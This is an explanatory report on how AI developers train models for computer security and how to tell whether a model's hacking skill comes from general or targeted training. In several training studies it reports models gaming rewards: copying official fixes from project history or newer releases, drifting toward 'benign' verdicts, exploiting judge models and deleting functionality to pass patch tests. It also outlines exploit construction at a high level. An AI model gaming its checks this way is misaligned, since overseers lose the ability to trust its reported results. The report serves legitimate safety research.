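# Security training of AI models by their developers, and how to tell where a model's hacking skill came from

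## Where a model's security skill can come from

Security training of AI models means training a language model on material chosen to improve its computer-security skills. Developers mostly present it as a way to help defenders, by teaching the model to find and fix flaws in software and write safer code. Some developers say they left such training out of a particular model. Models have become better at attacking software in both cases, and researchers disagree about whether this comes from general progress in coding and reasoning or from training aimed at security.

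### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what it should not. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of them variations on a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a part that belongs to no slice. The code sets no limit on the number of slices, so an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, and one slice then has the same number as the marker. The decoder treats a nonexistent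 neighbouring block as real, writes data outside its proper memory, and crashes.

A patch is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour. NIST calls it a "repair job". Keeping the intended behaviour is the hard part. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so a patch for the FFmpeg flaw could probably just refuse frames with tens of thousands. Often, though, nobody has written down what a program should do, and a model has to infer it from the rest of the code, as Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains. (Anthropic is the AI company that makes the Claude models.)

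An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain an unauthorised effect. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, thought it would be challenging to do this with the FFmpeg flaw, although the crash is simple to trigger. They also report an exploit for the operating system FreeBSD that gives full control of a server to someone who has not logged in. Offensive skill is the ability to turn flaws into exploits and to carry out attacks on systems, and a model that finds flaws well may still lack it.

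A common test of security skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, which began as a contest for people. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a program, website or other system that they have deliberately made vulnerable, and solvers complete the task by submitting the flag. Tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). One task that Anthropic describes involved analysing network traffic, extracting malware from it, and then decompiling and decrypting the malware. Anthropic estimated that this would take a skilled person an hour or more. A program can check a flag instantly, so these exercises are suitable for both testing and training models, but a correct flag doesn't show how the solver got it.

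### Where security material enters training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

Training data from the internet includes some security material whether or not developers want it, such as public databases of vulnerabilities, open-source code with its history of repairs, and walkthroughs of old capture-the-flag exercises. Developers can filter the data, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists removing dangerous knowledge as one use of such curation. But a filter that catches malware would still leave ordinary code and its repairs, which also show what a flaw looks like.

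Some developers add another training stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a "midtraining" phase after pretraining, with data on software engineering and on working in a command-line terminal. Both skills are also useful in security work.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by showing it worked examples and adjusting it to produce similar ones. *CyberFactory* (2026) turned public vulnerability records into tasks that a computer can run and check. It had a "teacher" model work through the tasks, then trained an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on the results.

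In reinforcement learning, the model practises by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. When a program can check success, developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each task runs in a training environment that provides files, tools and automatic scoring. Reflection's training run for Beam generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. Security tasks fit this format well. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a task in which the model is given a software project and a known bug, and must construct an input that triggers the bug. OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software for flaws, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

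### Five sources of skill

A good result on a security test can have any of five sources, and one model may draw on all of them.

The simplest source is general progress. As a model gets better at coding, reasoning and long tasks, it also gains security skill without any training aimed at it. In October 2025, Anthropic described its earlier models' capture-the-flag ability as a by-product of building generally useful assistants.

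In targeted security training, the developer chooses data, tasks or rewards to improve a model's security skills. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small team at Anthropic worked on the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided advanced exploitation and malware writing, and this restriction makes such training defensive.

Incidental practice is harder to classify. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build an ordinary coding environment by taking a public software project as it stood before a real fix, giving the model a description of the problem, and running hidden tests on its solution. The purpose is to teach software engineering, but debugging is also much of a vulnerability researcher's work. These environments also have loopholes. In the training runs that *Maco-RL* (2026) reports, models were rewarded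 after retrieving the official fix from the project's version history or copying working code from leftover files.

Searching a system for something its builders left unprotected closely resembles the early steps of an attack, but how much this practice carries over to security tasks is uncertain. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared related models with different later training and found that coding-oriented training sometimes clearly improved capture-the-flag results and sometimes made them much worse, depending on whether the data taught the kind of reasoning the exercises require.

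A model can seem skilled because it remembers published solutions. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only the written description of each challenge in picoCTF, a public set of exercises, and withheld the files needed to solve it. One model still recited the complete flag for 7.4% of the challenges. No model recited a complete flag on a second public set, so the problem varies considerably between tests. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in a reused set and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Memory may explain part of that gap, but the live tasks may also be harder. Models with web access can also look up solutions.

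Finally, a model may have latent skill that ordinary testing does not bring out. Elicitation means bringing it out through better prompts, tools, more attempts or light further training. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Every model's success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. If last year's score used a small budget and this year's used a large one, some of the improvement will therefore come from the budget rather than from training.

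### Attribution as a counterfactual

Attribution is the work of dividing a capability gain among its causes. It helps to write the question down. Let C(g, s) be the offensive score of a model with general training g and security training s, where s = 0 means no security training. The effect of the security training is then

C(g, s) − C(g, 0).

The model behind C(g, 0) is the same model without its security training, and usually nobody has built it. Research on training data uses the same idea. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes the natural "ground truth" to be the change in a model's test error after someone removes part of its training data and retrains it in the same way. *GUDA* (2026) extends this to whole groups of data. Both papers look for approximations because retraining is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing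 a leading AI system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer could sometimes get C(g, 0) with much less compute. If the security tasks came late and in a separate block, the developer could return to a saved copy of the model from before that block and repeat only the later steps. Filling the gap with extra coding tasks would also change g, while leaving it empty would give the model less training overall. The original and retrained models also need the same test, with unfamiliar tasks and equal budgets, or the measured difference will also reflect recall and elicitation.

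OpenAI came close to this comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its researchers trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model that already had extensive general training as an agent, on capture-the-flag tasks and saw minimal improvement. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses as an agent that would show up in any long task, and few came from gaps in security knowledge. So security training had little effect on top of that general training. The effect could be larger for a model without those general weaknesses.

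This is the awkward feature of the whole problem: the two causes can interact. Suppose four models got these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | No security training | With security training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker general training | 10 | 15 |
| Stronger general training | 30 | 60 |

Security training adds 5 points to the weaker model and 30 to the stronger one. The total gain from the top left of the table to the bottom right is 50 points. Better general training alone would have added 20 of those points, and security training alone would have added 5. The other 25 appear only when both are present, and there is no arithmetical reason to credit them to one rather than the other. The final model would lose 30 points without its security training and 45 with the weaker general training. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 75 points, one and a half times the total gain. *Ablation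 Based Counterfactuals* (2024) documents a related difficulty in image generators, where some outputs do not trace back to any single source of training data.

People outside the company nearly always see only one cell of such a table, C(g, s), the one for the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. The published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, fit two different accounts of where its security skill came from. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for its security abilities, which had followed from general improvements. Four days later, Beren Millidge (2026), an outsider, inferred from the results in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had included a large number of cybersecurity environments in training,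 perhaps for the first time.

### Why the cause matters

Forecasts of models' hacking skill depend on where that skill comes from. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in security scores since early 2025. If general training produced that lead, other developers' models should reach similar skill as they improve at coding and reasoning, and forecasters can watch those abilities for early warning. If security training produced it, the lead may be a one-time jump, and the next jump depends on what developers decide to train.

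A second practical question is whether leaving out security training works as a safeguard. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the company presented the model's weaker exploit-writing as deliberate. In the notation above, the omission lowers the score by C(g, s) − C(g, 0), but an attacker can still use the remaining capability, C(g, 0), which can grow with every improvement in general training. A developer could therefore lower the score greatly by leaving out all security training and still release a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands.

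The source of a model's security skill also affects how easily others could reproduce it. If the skill requires general training at the largest scale, only a few companies can afford to produce it, but if modest security training on top of a public model is enough, many groups can. The recipe in *CyberFactory* starts from an open-weight model and public vulnerability records. The resulting model succeeded in 58.1% of single attempts on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, with one hour per task. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can spread skill even from models whose developers keep the weights private. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, and anyone who has downloaded it can add the security training that the original developer left out.

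## How models are trained to find flaws, fix them and write secure code

Security training requires a supply of tasks and a way to score the answers. Public records from OSS-Fuzz can provide both for flaws in real software. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that triggered each crash and reruns it as the project changes, until the crash stops. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) searched the last day of code changes in these records for the one that had stopped the crash. This gave them the code before and after the patch, the patch itself and the triggering input for each of 1,507 vulnerabilities.

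The task depends on what the model is given and what it has to produce. Given the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, a model can practise writing an input that triggers the flaw or a patch that fixes it. Given the code from either before or after the fix, without being told which, it can practise judging whether the code is vulnerable. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines discovery, triggering and patching in one test with 920 vulnerabilities. Secure coding is different because the model writes new code, with no known flaw to check for.

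### Learning from labelled code

The simplest training example for finding flaws is a piece of code with a label. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 13,000 of these in Python, C and C++, roughly half of them vulnerable, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each piece of code is labelled as vulnerable or not, and the vulnerable ones are also labelled with the type of flaw, identified by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

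A label gives the right answer but not the reasoning behind it. Nie and colleagues therefore had two larger models analyse each example eight times, and kept the shortest analysis that ended in the correct answer. At first, neither model got most of the examples right. They wrote 73 pieces of guidance on 19 types of flaw and asked the models again, which produced around 30% more usable data. They then trained the small model to produce the same analyses without the guidance. It found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular software projects when given a tool for looking up related functions.

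The choice of harmless examples mattered a lot. Nie and colleagues first used only patched versions of the vulnerable functions. These often differed from the originals by a few lines, sometimes by a single added check, and the model learned to rely on such surface differences. Some of the patches had also failed to remove the flaw, so those functions were wrongly labeled "benign". Adding ordinary functions that had never had a known flaw helped with both problems.

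Reinforcement learning on the same kind of label made the model worse. The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method in which the model makes several attempts at each task. In its simplest form, training strengthens or weakens attempt *i* according to

A_i = R_i − R̄,

where R_i is the reward for that attempt and R̄ is the average reward for the group. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

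For vulnerable code, the model earned the highest reward only if it also named the correct type of flaw. After training, it answered "benign" much more often and missed more vulnerabilities. Nie and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favor "benign" as the safer answer, since that answer didn't require naming a type of flaw. On the hardest examples, where every attempt failed, training did not penalize the wrong answer.

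Later work tries to score a model's analysis as well as its verdict. *From SFT to RL* (2026) points out that a model can use faulty logic and still guess a common type of flaw, such as a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory). The paper has a second model judge the reasoning against a specification prepared from the true answer. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) requires a structured report with a verdict, a type of flaw and evidence from the code. Naming a closely related type earns partial credit, and a report that the scoring program can't read earns nothing.

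*VULPO* (2025) tested how much such additions help by removing them one at a time. Rewarding only a correct verdict gave the worst results and made training unstable. Rewarding the model for pointing to the right part of the code helped somewhat, and rewarding a correct explanation of the cause helped most. But rewarding explanations usually requires another model as judge, and the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

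### Rewards for triggering a crash

A model is unlikely to succeed by guessing when it has to make a program crash. Developers can build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around risky operations such as reading and writing memory. If a check fails while the program is running, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the type of error and the functions active at the time.

To write an input that triggers a flaw, the model has to work out how data travels from the program's entry point to the faulty line. It submits an input that should reach that line and uses the result to improve the next attempt. Reproducing a known vulnerability from a public report takes a human expert about five hours, according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues.

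Both CyberGym and *CyberFactory* accept an input *x* only if

x crashes the old version, and x does not crash the patched version.

The second condition is meant to stop the model from gaming the reward. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, inputs can trigger dozens of different crashes in a complex C or C++ project, so a model rewarded for any crash could ignore the intended flaw and look for an easier one.

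This test is unreliable when the patch is incomplete, because a correct input will then crash both versions and earn no credit. Wang and colleagues found 17 old patches that were incomplete, using inputs that agents produced during the CyberGym tests. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the outcome.

Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, uses the sanitizer's original report instead. The model must cause a crash with the same type of error, in the same function, as the original. The task description names both, so it always matches the scoring rule. The reward no longer depends on the quality of the patch, but the model could still be rewarded for triggering a different bug that causes the same type of error in the same function. Xiaomi also lets the model run the program under a debugger, as a human researcher would.

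Whether this counts as defensive training depends partly on how developers present it. A maintainer needs an input that triggers a bug to confirm it and test the patch, and an attacker needs one to start building an exploit. *CyberFactory* named its trained model OpenAegis, after a mythical shield, and describes its purpose as defensive. *MiMo-V2.6* calls the same kind of task a foundational offensive skill.

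Some training leaves out exploit writing. *Minerva* (2026), for example, trains models on analysts' tasks, such as matching a vulnerability to its catalogue entry, which a program can score by comparing identifiers. The paper warns that scores on exploit-related tests may rise anyway.

### Training models to write patches

A patching task needs a working copy of the vulnerable program and tests. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) gives the model four scripts. One runs the original program on the input that triggers the flaw, and another runs the patched program on the same input. The third runs the project's own tests, and the fourth resets the code. The model may edit the source code but not the tests or configuration files.

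In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automatically built more than 1,000 such tasks from CVE records, the entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities. They wrote the instructions as a user's bug report, so the model has to find the cause from the symptoms. Each task has a vulnerability test, which checks that the attack no longer works, and a functional test, which checks that the program still works. Before any patch, the vulnerability test must fail and the functional test must pass. Both must pass after the reference patch, and the model's own patch must also pass both.

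A model could easily game either test if it were the only one used. A patch that made FFmpeg refuse to open any video would keep the previous section's slice-numbering flaw from causing a crash, and a patch that changed nothing would pass every functional test. Using both tests rules out these tricks, but only if the functional tests cover the feature that the model might delete. The scripts in *Learning from Repair Experience* run the project's tests "if present", so a patch that deletes the feature would pass in a project without tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gives agents a written policy that forbids removing functionality instead of fixing it. This may discourage the behaviour, but the reward still needs a test that can detect it.

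A less obvious trick is to block only the attack used in the test. Human experts make this mistake too. When Luo and colleagues compared their tasks with an earlier set built by security experts, they found a patch that blocked a database attack written for MySQL but not variants for PostgreSQL. Another patch stopped attackers from using Unix-style file paths to escape a permitted folder, but didn't block Windows-style paths. Both patches could pass a test that replayed only the recorded attack. Many of the tests in *CVE-Factory* therefore use several entry points and forms of attack.

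Automatically built tests also have problems. Luo and colleagues ran their system on 554 recent vulnerabilities, and it reported success on 499, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those. In 94 cases the system had built an imitation of the vulnerable software instead of using the software itself. Some of the other tests searched the source code for particular text instead of running an attack, so a model could pass them with a cosmetic edit.

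The first version of the automatic judge wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases, mostly because it accepted excuses that earlier agents had written, such as that a project was too complex to build. Luo and colleagues then told the judge to ignore such excuses and gave it a list of specific faults to look for. The new version agreed with human reviewers on all 500 cases they checked. Any reward that depends on a model reading another model's explanation could fail as the first version did.

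Models can cheat here too by retrieving the official fix, as they did in *Maco-RL*, because most well-known vulnerabilities have a published patch. In Xiaomi's ordinary coding tasks, a model installed a newer release of the program it was supposed to fix and read the solution there. Others downloaded the corrected files from the project's website. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted later versions from the project history, and repeated the clean-up until a separate "hack agent" found no more leaks in the tasks. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

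Reflection takes further precautions, described in *Beam Model Technical Report*. It tests each patch in a separate environment, so that a model can't tamper with the grader by changing the system it worked in. A second model then examines the patches that passed, and any it identifies as successful cheating earn no reward.

Building and running old software takes a lot of resources, so some researchers avoid it. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) rewards a patch for resembling the human one in wording, structure and data flow. This takes little computation, but a good patch that takes a different approach gets a low score. A useless patch could also score well if the comparison covers whole functions, because a real patch may add only one line, and a function without that line still looks very similar to the correct version.

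### Claude's patches and the problem of grading them

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on patching in 2025. It gave the model vulnerabilities from CyberGym, with a description of each flaw and information about what the program was doing when it crashed. Claude wrote the patches, then graded each one against the patch a human had written. It judged that 15% of its patches had the same effect on the program as the human ones.

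The true success rate may be higher than 15%. As Anthropic acknowledges, programmers can often fix a vulnerability in several valid ways, and the comparison may count a correct alternative as a failure. For the FFmpeg flaw, one programmer might limit the number of slices, while another might store the slice numbers in a larger format so that none could match the marker. Both fixes could be correct, but a grader given only one as its reference might reject the other.

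The grading could also have been too generous, since the same model wrote and judged the patches. Anthropic's researchers examined a sample of the highest-scoring patches by hand and found them functionally identical to the ones the projects had adopted. This gives some reassurance about the patches Claude rated best, but an unknown number of the other 85% may also have been good, so the true success rate could be a good deal higher.

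Running the triggering input and the project's own tests would have given credit for valid alternatives to the human patch, but incomplete tests would again have been a problem. The choice of grading method matters even more in training than in evaluation, because a model rewarded for matching the human patch learns to imitate one programmer's solution, including any mistakes.

### Training models to write secure code

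For secure coding, the model gets an ordinary programming request and writes a program. The reward has to cover both whether the program works and whether it is secure.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses problems from programming competitions, which come with sample inputs and expected outputs. It runs the model's program on the sample inputs, then checks the code with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. Bandit reads the code without running it and flags risky constructions, such as weak cryptography or the `eval` command, which runs text as code. Serious findings reduce the reward. Because models rarely passed all the tests for a problem, *SecureCodeRL* also gives partial credit, so that they can learn from imperfect attempts.

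A static analyser takes little compute and works on almost any program in its language, but it mostly recognises patterns. So a model can learn to replace a flagged command with an equivalent one that the analyser doesn't flag, and it can lose reward for safe code that looks suspicious. Competition problems are also limited as training material, because their programs typically read some numbers and print an answer, while a web application has to handle passwords, uploaded files and hostile users.

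*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyser with a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so the model being trained could score well without writing useful code. The method therefore also rewards it for keeping its code close in length and structure to what it would have written before the training. The reward for security is high only when the code keeps that structure, and negative when the code is secure but too short to be useful.

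These checks are a substitute for testing whether the program works. They discourage the model from deleting parts of a program, but also from redesigning one that was unsafe from the start. If the original program didn't work, staying close to it won't make the new version work.

Hidden security tests are more direct because they attack the finished program, much as the vulnerability test does in a patching task. If the request is for a web page that accepts uploaded files, a test might upload a file whose name contains instructions to move up a few folders, then check whether the file ended up somewhere it shouldn't be. Swapping one dangerous command for another doesn't help the model pass, because the test checks what the program does. Keeping the tests hidden also makes it harder for the model to write code that handles only those cases.

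But someone has to write attacks for each task, and the model's code only has to withstand the ones they thought of. The model could also pass by making the program reject every file with an unusual name, so the functional tests need to include legitimate files with unusual names. Secure coding therefore needs both attacks and functional tests, as patching does.

### What open training studies have found

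Unlike most companies, researchers who train open-weight models often publish the starting model, the training data and the scores before and after.

Two projects from August 2025 trained models on capture-the-flag exercises. One of them, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, set up running versions of public challenges and was explicitly aimed at offensive tasks. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, the project used 658 challenges, trained models on 486 successful attempts and raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. Those attempts were checked only for the correct flag, so some may have taken shortcuts.

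*Cyber-Zero* (2025) had language models read public write-ups of old exercises and simulate the commands and results a solver would have seen, without running any of the exercises. Training on these simulations produced gains of up to 11.4 points, nearly the same as with real environments, although the two projects may not have used the same models and tests. The trained models may have partly learned how to go about an exercise, which a simulation can teach reasonably well.

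By 2026 the gains were larger, and researchers had moved from exercises to vulnerabilities in real software.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Test | Score before and after | Type of task | Comparison without security data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning on 4,000 recorded attempts at patching | Patching recent vulnerabilities | 5.3% → 35.8% | Defensive | Yes: 21.7% |
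| *CyberFactory* | Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning on triggering, patching and security questions | CyberGym | 29.6% → 58.1% | Mixed | No |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Qwen3.5-9B | Fine-tuning on several subjects, then reinforcement learning on about 1,000 triggering tasks | Xiaomi's own triggering test | 5.7 → 31.3 → 47.0 | Offensive, by its own description | No |

The most informative figure in the table is the 21.7% in the last column. Luo and colleagues trained the same starting model on 4,000 attempts at general tasks in a command-line terminal. It gained 16.4 points on the patching test, compared with 30.5 points for the model trained on vulnerabilities. General training therefore produced more than half of the improvement on this test without vulnerability tasks, and exactly half on a second patching test.

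The general attempts came from only 400 different tasks and the security attempts from more than 1,000, so some of the remaining difference may come from the greater variety of the security tasks rather than their subject. Records of what the models did suggest why general training helped so much. The starting model took about 16 steps per task and submitted patches without checking them. After training on vulnerabilities, it took about 58 steps, explored the code and tested its work, which are good habits in almost any programming task.

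Security training can also improve general skill, which makes it harder to tell where a model's skill came from. On Terminal-Bench, a test of general terminal work, the model trained on 4,000 security attempts scored 28.75% and the one trained on general tasks scored 27.5%, a difference of one task out of 80.

*VulnLLM-R* offers a partial contrast. Nie and colleagues added general mathematics, science and coding examples to their training data, but this didn't help the model detect vulnerabilities. They suspect the model had already seen plenty of similar material. There may also have been less for general training to improve, because judging a function from its code requires less planning and persistence than patching a running program.

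The 28.5-point gain in *CyberFactory* is harder to interpret. Some of its training tasks came from ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs. ARVO is also the source of 1,368 of the 1,507 vulnerabilities in CyberGym, the test that *CyberFactory* used. The paper's description of its training data doesn't mention removing bugs that also appear in CyberGym. If they stayed in, part of the gain could come from training on the same bugs used in the test.

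*CyberFactory* also shows how much a model can improve without any training, by making better use of skill it already has. To produce its examples, the project gave another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. GLM 5.2 solved 46.5% of the CyberGym tasks in 15 minutes each with the procedure, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. OpenAegis then learned to follow a similar procedure without being given one. Its score still depended on the set-up. It solved 52.1% of the tasks when it kept the full record of its work, and 58.1% when it summarised the record before running out of space.

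In *MiMo-V2.6*, the first stage of training, fine-tuning, raised the small model's score from 5.7 to 31.3. Only 14% of the fine-tuning material was security examples. The rest covered coding, visual design and general office work, and the scores don't show how much each part contributed. The second stage used only security tasks and raised the score from 31.3 to 47.0. This gain is better evidence that security practice works, at least on tasks like those the model practised, which were the same kind as the test tasks.

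Xiaomi trained separate copies of the model from the same starting point, one on security and others on coding, office work and web design, but reported each copy's results only for its own subject. Running the coding copy on the security test would show how much of the 15.7-point gain ordinary programming practice could have produced. Xiaomi has released the starting model and the training tasks, so other researchers could make this comparison themselves.

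## The view that offensive skill is a by-product of general progress

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train" it to have its cyber capabilities. They credited general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which they thought had made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic has not released the materials for a comparison like the one Xiaomi's data allows.

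Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. It cited the model's scores on a range of coding tests, the highest of any model so far, as evidence. Anthropic also argued that a model able to understand and change complicated software will be able to find and fix flaws in it. That argument does not cover exploiting the flaws.

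### How general skill could produce exploits

To write an exploit, as to trigger a crash, a model first has to read the code closely and follow the attacker's data to the faulty line, often across many files. Programmers do the same when they trace a wrong value back to its source.

The model also has to track the program's state, meaning what the program holds in memory at each moment. Some flaws cause harm only when two events happen in a particular order, or when one object sits next to another in memory. Ordinary debugging trains this skill too, especially in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves.

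Many exploits then combine several small effects. One flaw might let an attacker read memory that should be private, and another might let the attacker write to a location the first one revealed. Carlini and colleagues call this work "mostly mechanical" because it chains techniques that security researchers already understand well. A model can learn about those techniques from public writing during pretraining. The rest is often plain engineering. For the FreeBSD exploit, Mythos Preview had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of data but had room for only 200, so it split the attack across six network requests.

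Most attempts to find a flaw fail at first, and the model has to recover. In Anthropic's tests, Claude read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If the guess was wrong, it added debugging output or tried something else. A model practising on ordinary coding tasks follows much the same routine.

Recovery can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose an exploit takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is

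p^n.

With 20 steps and p = 0.8, this is about 1%. Now suppose the model notices its mistakes and can try each step up to *k* times. The chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n,

which is about 85% for k = 3. The model is no better at any single step, but it now usually succeeds. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a program will often repeat its mistake. Still, a sudden jump in exploits can come from a modest improvement in a general skill. The formula is the same whether the model learned to recover from coding tasks or from security tasks, so it makes the by-product view plausible without confirming it.

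Training experiments give the mechanism some direct support. Luo and colleagues got more than half of their improvement in patching from general terminal tasks, and OpenAI traced most of gpt-oss's remaining capture-the-flag failures to general weaknesses. But *Feyospace-v1* found that coding-oriented training sometimes made capture-the-flag results much worse. None of these experiments involved anything as hard as exploiting a modern browser. Coding tasks also reward programs that work, and it is not obvious that practice at them teaches a model to make a program fail in a precisely controlled way, as an exploit does.

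### The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers still considered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. They had asked it to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

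Anthropic then turned this experiment into a formal test, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript running in the engine can't normally do. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code, and other defences, so a success was only part of a real attack on Firefox.

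Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Almost all the successes used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Much of the rise from 2 to 181 working exploits therefore came from picking one of the two best bugs and exploiting it far more reliably.

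A smaller, earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better when Anthropic removed the two best bugs from the test. After reading a few of its attempts, the researchers suspected that it had recognised those bugs as promising, failed to turn them into exploits and neglected the others. If so, the model could already choose good targets but lacked the skill to exploit them.

A second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

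Anthropic designed both of those tests, but two newer ones came mainly from universities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and keeps V8's sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any of them in the same set-up. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs, with a limit of two hours per task. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in all three groups. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and the makers of ExploitBench checked the Claude results on that test.

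Memory could explain some of these successes, because all of the flaws in the two newer tests were already public. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs when it exploited a few old Linux flaws. But Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Attacks on these contracts were first reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12.

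The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found a clear improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish). The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

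| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws triggered | 67% (74% in a later report) | 83% | Anthropic; later figure from Epoch AI |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Crashes at the two lowest levels | About 250–275 | 595 | Carlini and colleagues |
| The Last Ones | Average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | AISI |
| ExploitGym | Working exploits of the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | Cheng and colleagues |
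| OSS-Fuzz projects | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred | 181 of 250 | Carlini and colleagues |

In the first three rows, which count crashes or partial progress, scores rose by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.4. In the last three, which required a complete exploit, they rose at least tenfold. Better general reliability would produce this pattern, as the arithmetic above suggests, but so would practice at writing exploits, which would help most with the final steps.

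### Cyber skill and software skill over time

Results from models released over a longer period might show whether cyber skill follows general skill, which one model's results can't. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates how long each task in its collection would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

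In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

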